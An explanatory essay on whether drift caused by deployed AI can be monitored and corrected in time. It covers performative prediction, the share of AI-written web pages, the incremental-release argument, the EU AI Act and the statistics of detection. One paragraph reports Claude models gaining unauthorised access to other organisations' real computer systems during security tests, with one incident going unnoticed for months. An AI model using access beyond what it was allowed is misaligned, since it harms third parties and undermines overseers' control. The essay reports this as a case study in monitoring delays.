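# Is drift in AI-shaped environments slow enough to monitor and correct?

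## How deployed AI changes the environment it works in

AI systems take in material from the world and put material back into it. A language model learns from web pages, and its users post what it writes on other web pages. A hospital's risk model reads patient records; doctors act on its scores and then record what happened to the patients. A released AI system's *deployment environment* is everything it takes in or acts on: texts, records, users, institutions and other AI systems.

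*Drift* is any change over time in the environment where a model is used. Developers fit a model to data from a particular period, so the fit tends to get worse as the environment changes. They usually respond by *retraining* the model, which means fitting it again on data from after its last release, and then releasing it again. But if the model caused part of the drift, the new release may cause more. Some people argue that such changes come in steps small enough to monitor and correct after release. Whether they are right depends first on what kind of change a release causes.

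### Two causes and two forms

A hospital's patients get older as the population ages. This is *outside drift*, because it would happen even if the hospital had never bought an AI system. *Model-induced drift* comes from the outputs of deployed AI systems. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, gives the example of a triage model, which helps staff decide which patients need care first. Using one may change which patients come to the hospital or when they arrive.

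Researchers call this second kind performative drift. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" changes the world instead of describing it. Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning with *Performative Prediction* (2020). They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, and D(θ) for the distribution of data observed once that model is in use. D changes with θ here, whereas in the textbook setting it is the same for every θ.

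Their framework assumes that the deployed model alone determines the population, so that releasing the same model in two different years must produce the same data. No real hospital is like that. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, therefore mix the two causes:

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

P_t is the part of the world that changes independently of the model at time t, and α_t, between 0 and 1, is that part's share of the data, so the model causes none of the drift when α_t = 1 and all of it when α_t = 0. Lee and Zrnic argue that the model rarely causes all the drift in realistic cases, because seasons, markets and policies also keep changing. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) points out that an ordinary drift detector registers only that the data changed, and that separating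 the causes takes other methods.

Model-induced drift takes two forms. One is a change in the model's inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift. In the triage example, different patients arrive, but a given set of symptoms still indicates the same illness. What the model learned about medicine therefore remains sound, even if it now receives cases that were rare in its training data.

In the other form, concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Fybish and Susnjak illustrate it with models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital after discharge. Staff arrange follow-up care for patients with high scores, which keeps some of them well. Suppose 30 in every 100 patients with a certain profile used to return, and follow-up cuts that to 18. The model's estimate of 30% was right when its developers fitted it, but it is now too high because staff acted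 on it.

Conversely, acting on a prediction can make it come true. A model predicts that a patient will probably die, the clinical team withdraws life-saving treatment in favour of supportive care, and the patient dies. The prediction is then counted as correct. If only accuracy were tracked, the model that kept people out of hospital would look worse than the one that may have contributed to deaths.

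### How outputs come back

Deployed AI changes its environment most visibly through published text. The public web is the largest source of training text for language models, according to Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, so what one generation of models writes becomes part of what the next one learns from. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, compared monthly samples of English-language websites from August 2022 to May 2025. Sites that their detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more alike in meaning than the others, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more factual errors, though, and writing styles did not become significantly more uniform. Dolezal and colleagues expect the change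 to matter most for pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large body of text. Later stages mostly use data that developers produce specifically for training.

Deployed AI also affects institutional records, where its influence is less conspicuous. When a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, and the extra cost can push the borrower into default. The bank's files then contain a default that the rating helped to cause. The bank also never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so the data for its next model covers only approved borrowers.

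People also change what they do. Recommendation systems influence their users' tastes. Fybish and Susnjak describe a patient who exaggerates symptoms in the discharge interview, knowing that "high-risk" people get extra care. Skills can change too, probably less visibly. Someone who lets a chatbot draft every letter gets less practice at drafting, and readers can no longer tell from the letters how well that person writes alone.

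Other AI systems can complete the feedback loop without human involvement. Gower-Winter and colleagues mention automated trading as a likely case. One program's order moves a price, other programs use that price as information about the market, and their orders move it further.

The changes a deployed model makes to its environment may not be visible immediately. Fybish and Susnjak cite work by Khritankov on feedback loops whose effects can be observed only after a model has been in use for some time.

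### Why a test before release cannot show the result

Before releasing a new model, θ₁, developers test it on data they already have. That data comes from a world in which people used an older model, θ₀, or none. The test therefore measures how well θ₁ does on D(θ₀), the distribution of data under the older model. Once released, θ₁ will have to work on D(θ₁), which nobody can sample before the release.

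The quantity that developers would like to know is what Perdomo and colleagues named the performative risk:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

This is the model's average error, ℓ, over data points Z from the population that exists once the model is in use. θ appears twice because the same model makes the predictions and helps to produce the cases. A bigger test set would only give a more precise estimate of the error on D(θ₀), which is the wrong population. In the readmission example, the hospital could test on a million old records and still get 30%, because nobody had acted on the new model's score in any of those cases.

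Developers can try to predict how people will respond to a model, or release it at one hospital first. Such a trial is useful, but it is already a release, and a small one can miss effects that depend on scale. If one clinic's triage model shortens its queues, patients may switch to it from a nearby clinic, but they would have no such reason to switch if every clinic used the model. Similarly, a chatbot with a thousand testers changes the web very little. Developers can also use algorithms that estimate the response directly, by varying the deployed model slightly and measuring how the data changes, but these too rely on data from after deployment. Lee and Zrnic prove guarantees for some of these algorithms.

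The size of the gap between a model's results on past data and its performance after release depends on how strongly the environment responds to the model. Rain does not respond to the forecast, so the gap is small for a weather model. For cases where the response is strong, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to the new data and release it, and the data shifts again, so the model in use is never quite right. Monitoring after release is needed in these cases because it collects evidence that did not exist earlier.

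### How much of the web has changed

Text on the web is the channel that researchers have measured best. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an essay from the Pew Research Center, an American research institute, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies the public web about once a month. They took 10,000 random pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. The researchers ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. This threshold includes pages that a person wrote and an AI system then edited substantially.

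In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

The 35% describes dated pages, not everything new on the web. According to the methodology the Pew Research Center published with the essay, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable date, and those pages are not a random selection. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably false alarms. As a check, the Pew team ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with the open one in 96% of cases.

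The change is very uneven across types of site. Pew's half-yearly averages run as follows:

| Domain | First half of 2022 | Second half of 2024 | First half of 2026 | Pages in the last sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.08% | 4.70% | 9.35% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.68% | 2.10% | 4.59% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.51% | 0.57% | 1.03% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.39% | 1.72% | 0.76% | 669 |

On government pages, by contrast, AI content seems to fall after 2024. Voronoi's *Major Online Domains Now Have More AI Content; But By How Much?* (2026), a chart based on the Pew data, suggests that controls on AI in official communications may explain the fall, but also repeats Pew's caution that the .gov sample is small. The peak is based on 545 pages and the low point on 669, or roughly nine flagged pages against five. By a simple significance test, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in six.

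A larger study by Visokay and colleagues estimates that the AI-written share of .gov pages rose from 2.5% in early 2024 to 5.8% in August 2026, so the fall in Pew's series is probably noise. The study analysed 5.1 million web pages in all languages, from crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. It used crawls from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a false alarm, to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human text, and collections of known AI text to estimate how much they miss.

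Their overall estimate, about 24% of pages in August 2026 and 33% of English pages, is also much higher than Pew's 10%. Missed AI text accounts for some of the difference. The open detector caught about 72% of the AI-generated texts in one large English test set, and correcting for that would raise Pew's estimate to around 14%. Much of the rest probably comes from which pages each team counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, while Pew scored every English page it collected, including homepages, forums and category pages, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*. Detectors also go out of date as models change, so the amount of AI text is less certain than the direction of the trend.

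The speed is harder to agree on because it depends on whether one counts all pages or only new ones. Dolezal and colleagues estimate that about 35% of newly published websites had AI-generated or AI-assisted text by mid-2025, up from essentially none before ChatGPT. Graphite, a search-marketing firm, measured the AI share of new English-language articles. By its count, the share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48% in the second year, and has stayed near 50% since about January 2025 (reported in The Star, *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened*, 2026).

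The same change can look gradual or already complete, depending on which pages are sampled. Suppose AI writes half of all new pages from the first day, and new pages replace a fifth of the web each year. AI-written pages then make up 10% of the web after one year, 18% after two and about 24% after three. Someone who samples the whole web sees a gradual rise and might conclude that there is plenty of time to respond. But a sample of only new pages would show an AI share of 50% from the first day, which means the change in how people write for the web happened before the overall share began to rise.

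If AI wrote a constant share of new pages, its share of all pages would, by this arithmetic, grow more slowly each year, by 10 percentage points in the first year, then 8, then 6. Visokay and colleagues found that growth on the real web has sped up instead, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since then. AI may now be spreading to pages that are not articles, or people may be publishing more pages than before or revising old ones with AI, but the published figures do not show whether any of these is the cause. About four-fifths of the increase since the end of 2021 came from sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, so someone who watched only well-known sites would have seen a much smaller increase.

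## The argument that gradual drift can be monitored and corrected

Developers cannot sample the world that a new model will create, so they have to learn from what happens after its release. Many of them think this is good enough. In their view, a deployed model changes its environment gradually, so people can notice problems and fix them while the damage is still small. An advantage of this approach is that it does not depend on predictions about the social effects of AI, which have often been wrong. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, point out in a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the rise of AI companions surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people expected did not happen.

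This incremental argument has five premises:

1. Small steps: the environment changes little between one observation and the next.
2. Speed: response time, which covers noticing a harmful change, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and fixing it, is shorter than the time a harmful amount of drift takes to build up.
3. Proportion: a small change in the environment causes a small change in the system's behaviour and in the harm it does.
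4. Visibility: the change shows in something that somebody measures.
5. Reversibility: a repair is still available once people know that they need one.

If all five premises hold, monitoring after release can track the drift and correct it before it does serious harm. But showing that a change is gradual establishes only premise 1.

### A town with slowly changing water

A hypothetical town takes its water from a reservoir beside a new road. Road salt raises the reservoir's salt content by 2 milligrams per litre every week, and the water becomes harmful in week 50, when it reaches 100 milligrams per litre above the original level. A technician tests the water daily with a meter that detects differences of at least 10 milligrams per litre from a reference sample. Every Monday, the technician recalibrates the meter, using that morning's tap water as the new reference.

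The salt rises by 2 milligrams from one Monday to the next, a fifth of what the meter can detect, so the meter reads "no change" every day for a year while the salt rises by 104 milligrams. The steps are small, as premise 1 requires, but premise 4 (visibility) is false. Smaller steps would make the change harder to detect, and so would recalibrating the meter every day. If the technician had kept a sealed bottle from the first week as the reference, the meter would have registered the change in week 5.

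Even with that bottle, the town may respond too slowly. Suppose that after the alarm in week 5, chemists need 5 weeks to find the source, the council needs 10 to agree on a filter, and builders need 20 to install it. The filter is ready in week 40, ten weeks before the water becomes harmful. If the builders need 40 weeks instead, it is ready in week 60, ten weeks too late. The salt rises at the same rate in both cases, so establishing premise 2 (speed) requires knowing how quickly the town reacts as well as how quickly the water changes.

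Now suppose the town has old lead pipes with a mineral coating that keeps the lead out of the water. The coating holds until the salt is 60 milligrams above its original level, and then breaks up within days. This happens in week 30. The salt rose by 2 milligrams that week, as it did every week, but the water is now poisonous. The council had counted on having fifty weeks because it assumed that slightly more salt would do slightly more harm. That assumption is premise 3 (proportion), and without it the council cannot tell how quickly it needs to act.

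Finally, suppose the only repair is to go back to an old spring outside the town, which its owner filled in during week 3 because nobody was using it. The alarm in week 5 comes early enough, but premise 5 (reversibility) has already failed.

The premises partly overlap. If nobody ever notices a change, nobody can respond to it in time, so a failure of visibility is also a failure of speed. Separating them is still useful because they call for different remedies. For example, a town whose meter always reads "no change" would need to fix the meter before hiring more builders could help.

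### Retraining as the standard repair

Retraining, the usual response to drift, can resemble the Monday recalibration. Suppose a team retrains its model every month on that month's data and tests it on a held-back part of the same data. The test score measures how well the model fits the current month, so it could stay the same for years even if outcomes for patients or borrowers got slightly worse every month.

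Retraining is usually the right response to outside drift. As a hospital's patients get older, its new records cover more old people, and a model retrained on those records adjusts to the change. Retraining also helps with premise 2 (speed), since a team can automate much of the work.

But if the team measures only error on recent data, it is assuming premise 4 (visibility). The practice also depends on recent data showing what the model should do. In the readmission example, a retrained model would learn the lower readmission rate that follow-up care produced, and might drop the patients who received that care from the follow-up list even though it kept them well. Repeated retraining settles down in such cases only under certain mathematical conditions. Even then, it restores the model's fit to the environment but may leave the environment unchanged.

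### OpenAI's case for learning from releases

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any cognitive task as well as a person, to arrive in one sudden step. It initially held back its early language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) instead describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI's policy of releasing these systems one after another, which it calls iterative deployment, is meant to help developers make each new system safer and give society time to adapt.

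There is a good case for releasing models gradually. If a company withheld four generations of models and released only the fifth, the public would have to deal all at once with changes that could have come in five steps.

OpenAI supports premise 1 (small steps) by pointing out that models have steadily become more useful over the years. But premise 1 is about the models' environment, which can change a lot after a single release, as writing for the web did after ChatGPT came out.

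OpenAI also defends premise 4 (visibility). It tests models before and after release and monitors them in use, though it admits that safety is often harder to measure than abilities such as solving math problems. It lists shifts in society's dominant values and norms among possible failures, but does not name a measurement that would reveal such a shift.

OpenAI gives less support to premises 2 and 3. It does not estimate how long society needs to adapt, and it expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years. It thinks the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's world than today's differs from the world of the 1500s. If so, people may have to adapt faster than ever before. On proportion, the company warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

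On reversibility, OpenAI wants people to be able to intervene and deactivate a system's capabilities, and it may restrict risky models to trusted users or secure settings. Switching off a model stops its output, but it does not remove the pages the model has already written from the web or immediately restore skills that people have stopped practising.

According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the statement's burden of proof subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Slow drift is unlikely to produce such evidence early, so a company that followed this rule would depend heavily on premises 2 (speed) and 4 (visibility) being true.

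### Slow diffusion and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on the slow pace of adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however fast the models improve, because companies first have to turn new methods into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

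They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They looked at about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, in areas such as insurance and criminal justice, and concluded that most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that would not be available for a real early warning.

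Slow adoption supports premise 2 (speed) less than it first appears to, because the habits and institutions that delay adoption can also delay repair. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising. They use this example to show how long it can take to adopt a useful technology, but it also shows how long a known problem can go unrepaired. They acknowledge this difficulty for regulators, and call regulators' failure to keep up with technology the pacing problem.

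Adoption in their sense can also be slow while drift is fast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Around that time, by Graphite's count, AI was writing nearly half of new English-language articles. A person can produce several web pages in a few minutes with a chatbot, so AI can change a shared environment long before organisations reorganise their work around it.

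Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that premise 4 (visibility) has limits. When a self-driving car crashes, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product. For social media, this link is extremely hard to establish, and researchers still disagree about it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, and they recommend more monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails. Model-induced drift seems closer to social media, since its effects spread over many people and mix with outside drift.

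They address premises 3 (proportion) and 5 (reversibility) through resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. Engineers can build in automatic cut-offs and make actions reversible. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, new curbs on trading included circuit breakers. Resilience can limit the damage from a sudden shock, so their argument relies less on premise 3 than OpenAI's does. It also requires less reversibility, because the aim is to preserve what matters about a system as it changes, not necessarily to restore its earlier state. They consider slow, accumulating harms serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, while others see gradual change itself as the danger.

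Society still has to build this resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on building it underwhelming. They also say that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, since an attacker need not wait for organisations to change. Their guide describes the "normal technology" view as both a prescription and a prediction. Resilience is still largely a prescription, so it is not yet evidence that repairs will be available.

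### The argument in European law

The European Union has written parts of the incremental argument into its AI Act. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to monitor them once they are on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, a provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

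This makes premise 4 (visibility) a legal duty, but a limited one. Providers must check whether a system still meets the Act's requirements, and a hospital's model could pass that check every year while the hospital changed around it. Article 72 also sets no deadline for acting on the results, so it does not guarantee premise 2 (speed).

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals directly with model-induced drift. It applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. The rule does not cover a model that stays fixed in use, even though such a model can also affect which patients arrive or which borrowers default. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that its developer retrains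 once a year.

As of December 2026, Article 72 formally applies but Article 15 does not. Most of the Act applied from 2 August 2026. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists the exceptions, which include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements for those systems, including Article 15, but not the chapter that contains Article 72. Providers therefore have a duty to monitor their systems before the requirements they must monitor against apply. Those requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing trade association. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

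The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national oversight. It postpones the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months. At the recent growth rate that Visokay and colleagues measured, the AI-written share of web pages would rise by about 11 percentage points in that time. Those rules are not about web text, but the figure gives a sense of how far a gradual change can go during one regulatory delay.

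## How slow drift must be for monitoring to keep up

A sixteen-month delay matters more the faster harm builds up during it, and the same is true of any drift that people call slow. Testing premises 1 (small steps) and 2 (speed) therefore means comparing how fast harm grows with how fast people can respond.

### Harm that builds up before a repair

Suppose a hospital repairs a harmful change six months after it begins. If the change raises the error rate of the hospital's triage model by one percentage point a month, the rate will be six points higher by then. With steady drift like this, the increase is proportional to the response time, so responding twice as fast halves the increase.

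Model-induced drift can grow faster than that, because each round of outputs can influence the next. Suppose the harm affects 1% of cases at first and doubles every three months. It affects 4% of cases after six months and 16% after a year. Taking a year to respond instead of six months therefore quadruples the harm, compared with doubling it in the first example.

When harm doubles at a steady rate, the time left before it reaches some limit is

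$$T = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{limit}}{\text{present level}}\right)$$

If the harm doubles every three months, a hospital that notices it at 1% and can tolerate at most 8% has three doublings, or nine months, to correct it. Better instruments that detect the harm at 0.5% would add only three months. If the harm doubles every six weeks instead, the hospital has four and a half months after noticing it at 1%, so a repair that takes six months comes too late.

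Even repairing a model in time doesn't help the people it has already harmed. With 1,000 patients a month, the hospital in the first example makes about 180 extra errors before it fixes the model.

Noticing a problem can take up much of the response time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, but missed an incident from January 2026 because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found that set only in August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The incident was not drift, but it took at least six months to notice even though Anthropic had the transcript all along.

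### How many cases it takes to notice a change

To notice that a model fails more often than before, a monitoring team needs enough cases whose outcomes it knows. Suppose the failure rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. Statisticians commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and ask for an 80% chance of noticing a real change of the stated size (the power). If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after, the number of cases needed from each period is about

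$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

This comes to about 7,700 cases before the change and the same number after it. The Pew Research Center's monthly samples of 10,000 web pages would be just large enough. A hospital that discharges 1,000 patients a month would need nearly eight months of data after the change, which is longer than the whole response time in the earlier example.

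Rare failures are much harder to track. A rise from 0.01% to 0.015% is also a 50% increase, but detecting it takes about 780,000 cases per period, and the same hospital would need 65 years to see that many.

The difference between the two rates is squared in the formula, so a change half as large takes roughly four times as many cases to detect. This is a problem for the incremental argument, which treats small steps as an advantage. If the rate rises evenly from 1% to 1.5% over a year, a team that compares each month with the month before would need about 910,000 cases a month to detect a single step. A team that compares the end of the year with the beginning needs only 7,700 cases from each. If a long record has already established the original rate almost exactly, about 3,500 recent cases are enough. The sealed bottle in the water supply example helps the technician in the same way.

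Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that a clinical model can get worse for one group of patients while its average performance looks fine. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% in a group that makes up 5% of patients, a hospital would need 7,700 cases from that group, or about 154,000 overall.

Testing more often does not solve the problem, because each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. A team that runs a fresh test every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. Factories have long dealt with this by using control charts, which plot a running statistic and raise an alarm when it crosses a limit. Engineers set the limit so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays low, but real changes then need stronger evidence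 and so usually take longer to detect.

### The best a learner can do while the world changes

Retraining also needs data, and drift gradually makes old data out of date. A model trained on only the last few hundred cases will fit a good deal of noise, while one trained on many years of data will fit conditions that have since changed.

Suppose the team uses the n most recent cases. The error due to chance is about √(d/n), where d measures the complexity of the model, roughly the number of separate things it has to learn from the data. The error due to staleness is about nD, where D is the amount of drift per case, because the oldest case in the window is n cases old. Leaving out constant factors, the total is

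$$E(n) = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + nD$$

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window, and putting that back into the formula gives the smallest error:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d}\;n^{-3/2} + D = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^* = \left(\frac{d}{4D^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad E(n^*) \approx 1.89\,(dD)^{1/3}$$

If d = 1 and D = one millionth, the best window is about 6,300 cases. Its error is about 0.019, two-thirds of it from chance and one-third from staleness. A window of 1,000 cases gives an error of 0.033, and one of 50,000 gives 0.054.

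The error is proportional to the cube root of the drift rate. If the world changes eight times more slowly, the error only halves, to about 0.009, and the team needs a window four times as long. Cutting the error to a tenth requires drift a thousand times slower. But the same relationship supports the incremental argument, because if drift suddenly becomes eight times faster, the error only doubles, provided the team shortens its window. In this model, tracking gets gradually worse as drift speeds up, and there is no critical speed at which it breaks down.

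D is drift per case, so the same drift per month can be harder for a small organisation to track. Suppose the right answers change by 0.1 percentage points a month. A hospital that learns 1,000 outcomes a month has D = one millionth, as above. For one that learns 10,000, D is a tenth as large, and the best error is about 0.009 instead of 0.019. Greater complexity, d, increases the error in the same way as drift does. At d = 1,000, the smaller hospital's error would be ten times as large, about 0.19. There is no agreed value of d for a large language model, so the formula shows how error scales but does not predict a particular chatbot's error.

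The theory behind this goes back to the early 1990s. In *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements* (1994), David Helmbold and Philip Long studied a learner that predicts yes-or-no labels while the rule behind the labels changes slightly from one case to the next. They assumed noise-free labels, so chance error shrinks like d/n, much faster than √(d/n), and the best total error scales with √(dD). With d = 1 and D = one millionth, the total error is roughly 0.002, about a tenth of the error with noise. For some families of rules, they also proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, however much computing power it has.

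Peter Bartlett's *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (1992) had already analysed learning when the mix of cases changes too. Rakesh Barve and Long built on Bartlett's models in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (1997). The paper gives the cube-root rate for noisy data, apart from a logarithmic factor, and shows that no method can beat it in the worst case.

A team can choose the best window this way only if it knows D in advance, which it rarely does. Later algorithms estimate the window from the data. The algorithm in Alessio Mazzetto and Eli Upfal's *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) in effect lengthens the window until older cases differ from newer ones by more than chance would explain. It does nearly as well as a learner that knows the drift from the start.

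These are worst-case results, and a team can sometimes do better. Seasonal changes, for instance, follow a pattern that a model can learn and extrapolate. But the simple formula assumes that outcomes arrive immediately and that D stays the same whatever the team does. With model-induced drift, a newly retrained model may change D.

### What monitoring methods can detect now

In hospitals, the true outcome often arrives late, costs a lot to establish or never becomes available. According to Dolin and colleagues, researchers sometimes use billing codes or laboratory results instead, or readmission within 30 days in place of outcomes at 90 days. These substitutes shorten the wait, but they add noise and can become less reliable over time.

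Other methods don't need outcomes. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, an algorithm that uses disagreement between predictive models. The general idea is to take several models that fit the old data about equally well. They give similar answers for familiar kinds of patients. If they begin to disagree more often, the hospital is probably seeing patients the old data gave little information about, so its own model has become less trustworthy.

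Many changes in data do no damage, and people would soon ignore a detector that flagged every one. Nguyen and colleagues report that their detector, D3M, gives few false alarms when the data shifts but the model still works. They also prove bounds on how many cases D3M needs in order to detect harmful shifts reliably, and they tested it on standard test data and a large set of internal medicine records.

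D3M could save months where outcomes are slow to arrive, but without outcome data, no method can detect a change in outcomes that leaves the inputs unchanged. Model-induced drift often takes this form. In the readmission example, the patients who received follow-up looked the same as before, so models that had made matching predictions for them would continue to do so, and those predictions would all be wrong.

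Once a team has detected drift, it still has to find the cause. Gower-Winter and colleagues propose a test called CheckerBoard, which works like a controlled experiment. For example, a spam filter could hand some of its incoming emails to the test. CheckerBoard divides these emails by a single feature, such as length. It labels every short email as spam and every long one as legitimate for a set period, then repeatedly swaps the labels. If spammers react to the filter, short emails should become rarer when the test labels them as spam and more common when it labels them as legitimate. Drift from other causes should not follow this schedule. After many swaps, a statistical test compares the changes under the two labels.

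In simulations of 100,000 cases each, CheckerBoard detected model-induced drift more often when the periods between swaps were longer, and tended to miss weak drift when they were short. It also detected drift less often as more of the cases went to the ordinary model instead of the test. When there was no model-induced drift, it still reported some in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no existing dataset in which anyone had detected such drift, so they used artificial data and real data with drift added.

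The test also has a drawback, because every case used in it gets a label unrelated to its merits. That may be acceptable for a small share of emails, but a hospital could hardly give patients arbitrary risk scores for months.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) looks for monitoring methods that a hospital could use. Its example is a model that predicts unplanned readmissions, whose apparent accuracy depends on how much staff act on its predictions. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would return without follow-up. Staff follow up with 80 of the 100, chosen regardless of risk, which lowers the return rate among those 80 from 60% to 36%. About 41 of the 100 patients then return, so the model's flags appear to be right only 41% of the time. If staff come to trust the model more and follow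 up with all 100, the figure drops to 36%, although the model is as good as before. For patients the model rates as safe, follow-up makes it look more accurate than it is, which can hide a real decline.

A hospital can correct for this by accounting for who received follow-up, but only if some similar patients went without it. It can also assign follow-up at random for a time, which gives cleaner evidence but withholds care from some patients who might benefit. Both methods take time. If only 20 of every 100 flagged patients go without follow-up, the hospital needs five times as long to collect a given number of these cases as it would if no flagged patients received follow-up.

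The hospital must also decide what counts as a failure. Feng and colleagues consider three criteria. The first tests whether predictions are reliable enough on average, which is easy to explain but can miss a decline in one group of patients. The second, which is stricter, applies the same test to each of several groups chosen in advance. The strictest tests whether the model is overconfident about any group at all. It can raise an alarm sooner, but the alarm may only mean that the model was never well calibrated. Feng and colleagues think detection speed deserves much more weight where errors can cost lives, since the aim is to limit how many patients a faulty model affects.

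### What slows monitoring in practice

Many clinical AI products have no systematic monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They describe existing checks as often manual and sporadic, and warn that patients may already have suffered serious harm by the time clinicians notice a decline in a model's performance. Their paper covers only predictive models, such as risk scores, and not language models.

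The obstacles outside medicine are similar. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring, with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, including difficulties at every stage of a response.

Drift is hard to notice because organisations often lack reliable correct answers to compare a system's outputs with, and many have not established what normal performance looks like. Some effects appear only after long observation, which requires extra record-keeping. Participants called comprehensive monitoring costly, and one asked how to tell when a model has gone stale.

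Drift is harder to diagnose because developers may not know how customers use their models, and customers may not know how the models work. Participants also said people do not think enough about the feedback loop between AI systems and their users, where much model-induced drift begins.

Decisions also take time. Participants wanted agreed thresholds for how far performance may stray before someone has to act. They said it was often unclear how to respond to an anomaly or who was responsible for fixing it. One participant complained that months can pass before an organisation approves even a study exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects. If harm doubles every three months, it will double during a three-month wait for approval, before the study begins.

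Suppliers keep adding AI features to existing products faster than some customers can work out how to monitor them. Rao and colleagues quote a warning from the literature that technical standards written now are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. They list how often to monitor as an open question.

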